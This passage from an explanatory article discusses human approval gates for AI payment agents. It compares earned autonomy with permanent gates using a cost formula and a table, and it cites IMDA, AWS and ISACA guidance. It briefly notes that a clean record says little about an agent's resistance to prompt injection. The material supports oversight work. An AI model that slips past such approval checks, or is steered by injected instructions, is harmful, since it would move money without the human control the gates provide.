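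Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published more general advice in January 2026, in a voluntary framework for organisations that use AI agents. It advises them to limit an agent's tools and access from the start, and to define checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's next step, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that people may come to trust an agent too much, so organisations should keep testing whether their oversight works.

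### Earned autonomy and permanent gates

An organisation can let an agent earn autonomy, removing gates as its record improves, or it can keep permanent gates on certain actions. The cost formula helps show when each policy makes sense. After n clean payments, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate. If delay costs nothing, a gate costs more than it saves once n exceeds 3 × c × L / R, even if the failure rate is at that upper bound. The table assumes that approvers catch 40% of bad payments and that each review costs $5.

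| Loss from one bad payment | Clean payments needed to lift the gate |
| --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 240 |
| $100,000 | 24,000 |
| $5 million | 1.2 million |

An agent that prepares 10,000 payments a day could reach the first figure within an hour and the second in three days. The third would take 120 days, about twice as long as the gap between Anthropic's releases of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Few banks would have enough payments of that size for the test anyway. All three figures are minimums, because a clean record is weak evidence that an agent can resist prompt injection and may be partly due to the approvers.

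Earned autonomy therefore suits frequent actions where mistakes cause small losses. But the team that runs an agent benefits when gates are removed, so it may be lenient about what counts as a clean record and has less reason to notice when the agent gets worse.

A permanent gate avoids these arguments, but it can remain in place after it stops being useful. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 10,000 wrong, and an approver catches 40% of the bad payments but wrongly refuses one good payment in 1,000. The approver will stop about 25 good payments for every bad one. That may be acceptable for $5 million wires, where someone can telephone the customer and release the payment an hour later, but it would be absurd for $50 refunds. An organisation should therefore review its permanent gates from time to time, even though no agent can earn an exemption from them through its record.

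Many organisations combine the two policies. Banks raise an experienced employee's payment limit but still require a second log-in to release the money. AWS's guidance on AI agents requires automated tests and approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner, before an organisation gives an agent more autonomy, changes its model or alters its safeguards. Minor wording changes to the agent's instructions need only the automated tests.

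Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for technology auditors, told Daly that companies should reassess their controls whenever they change an agent's model, tools, instructions or mandate, and that the depth of the review should depend on the risk.

A bank could apply both policies to its payment agent. At first, a person would approve every action. After several hundred payments to known suppliers without a problem, the agent could pay them up to $1,000 at a time without approval, within a daily limit, while staff checked a random sample. A new version of the agent would have to build its own record before it could do the same. Payments above $125,000, payments to new accounts and changes to the agent's own permissions would always need a person's approval.
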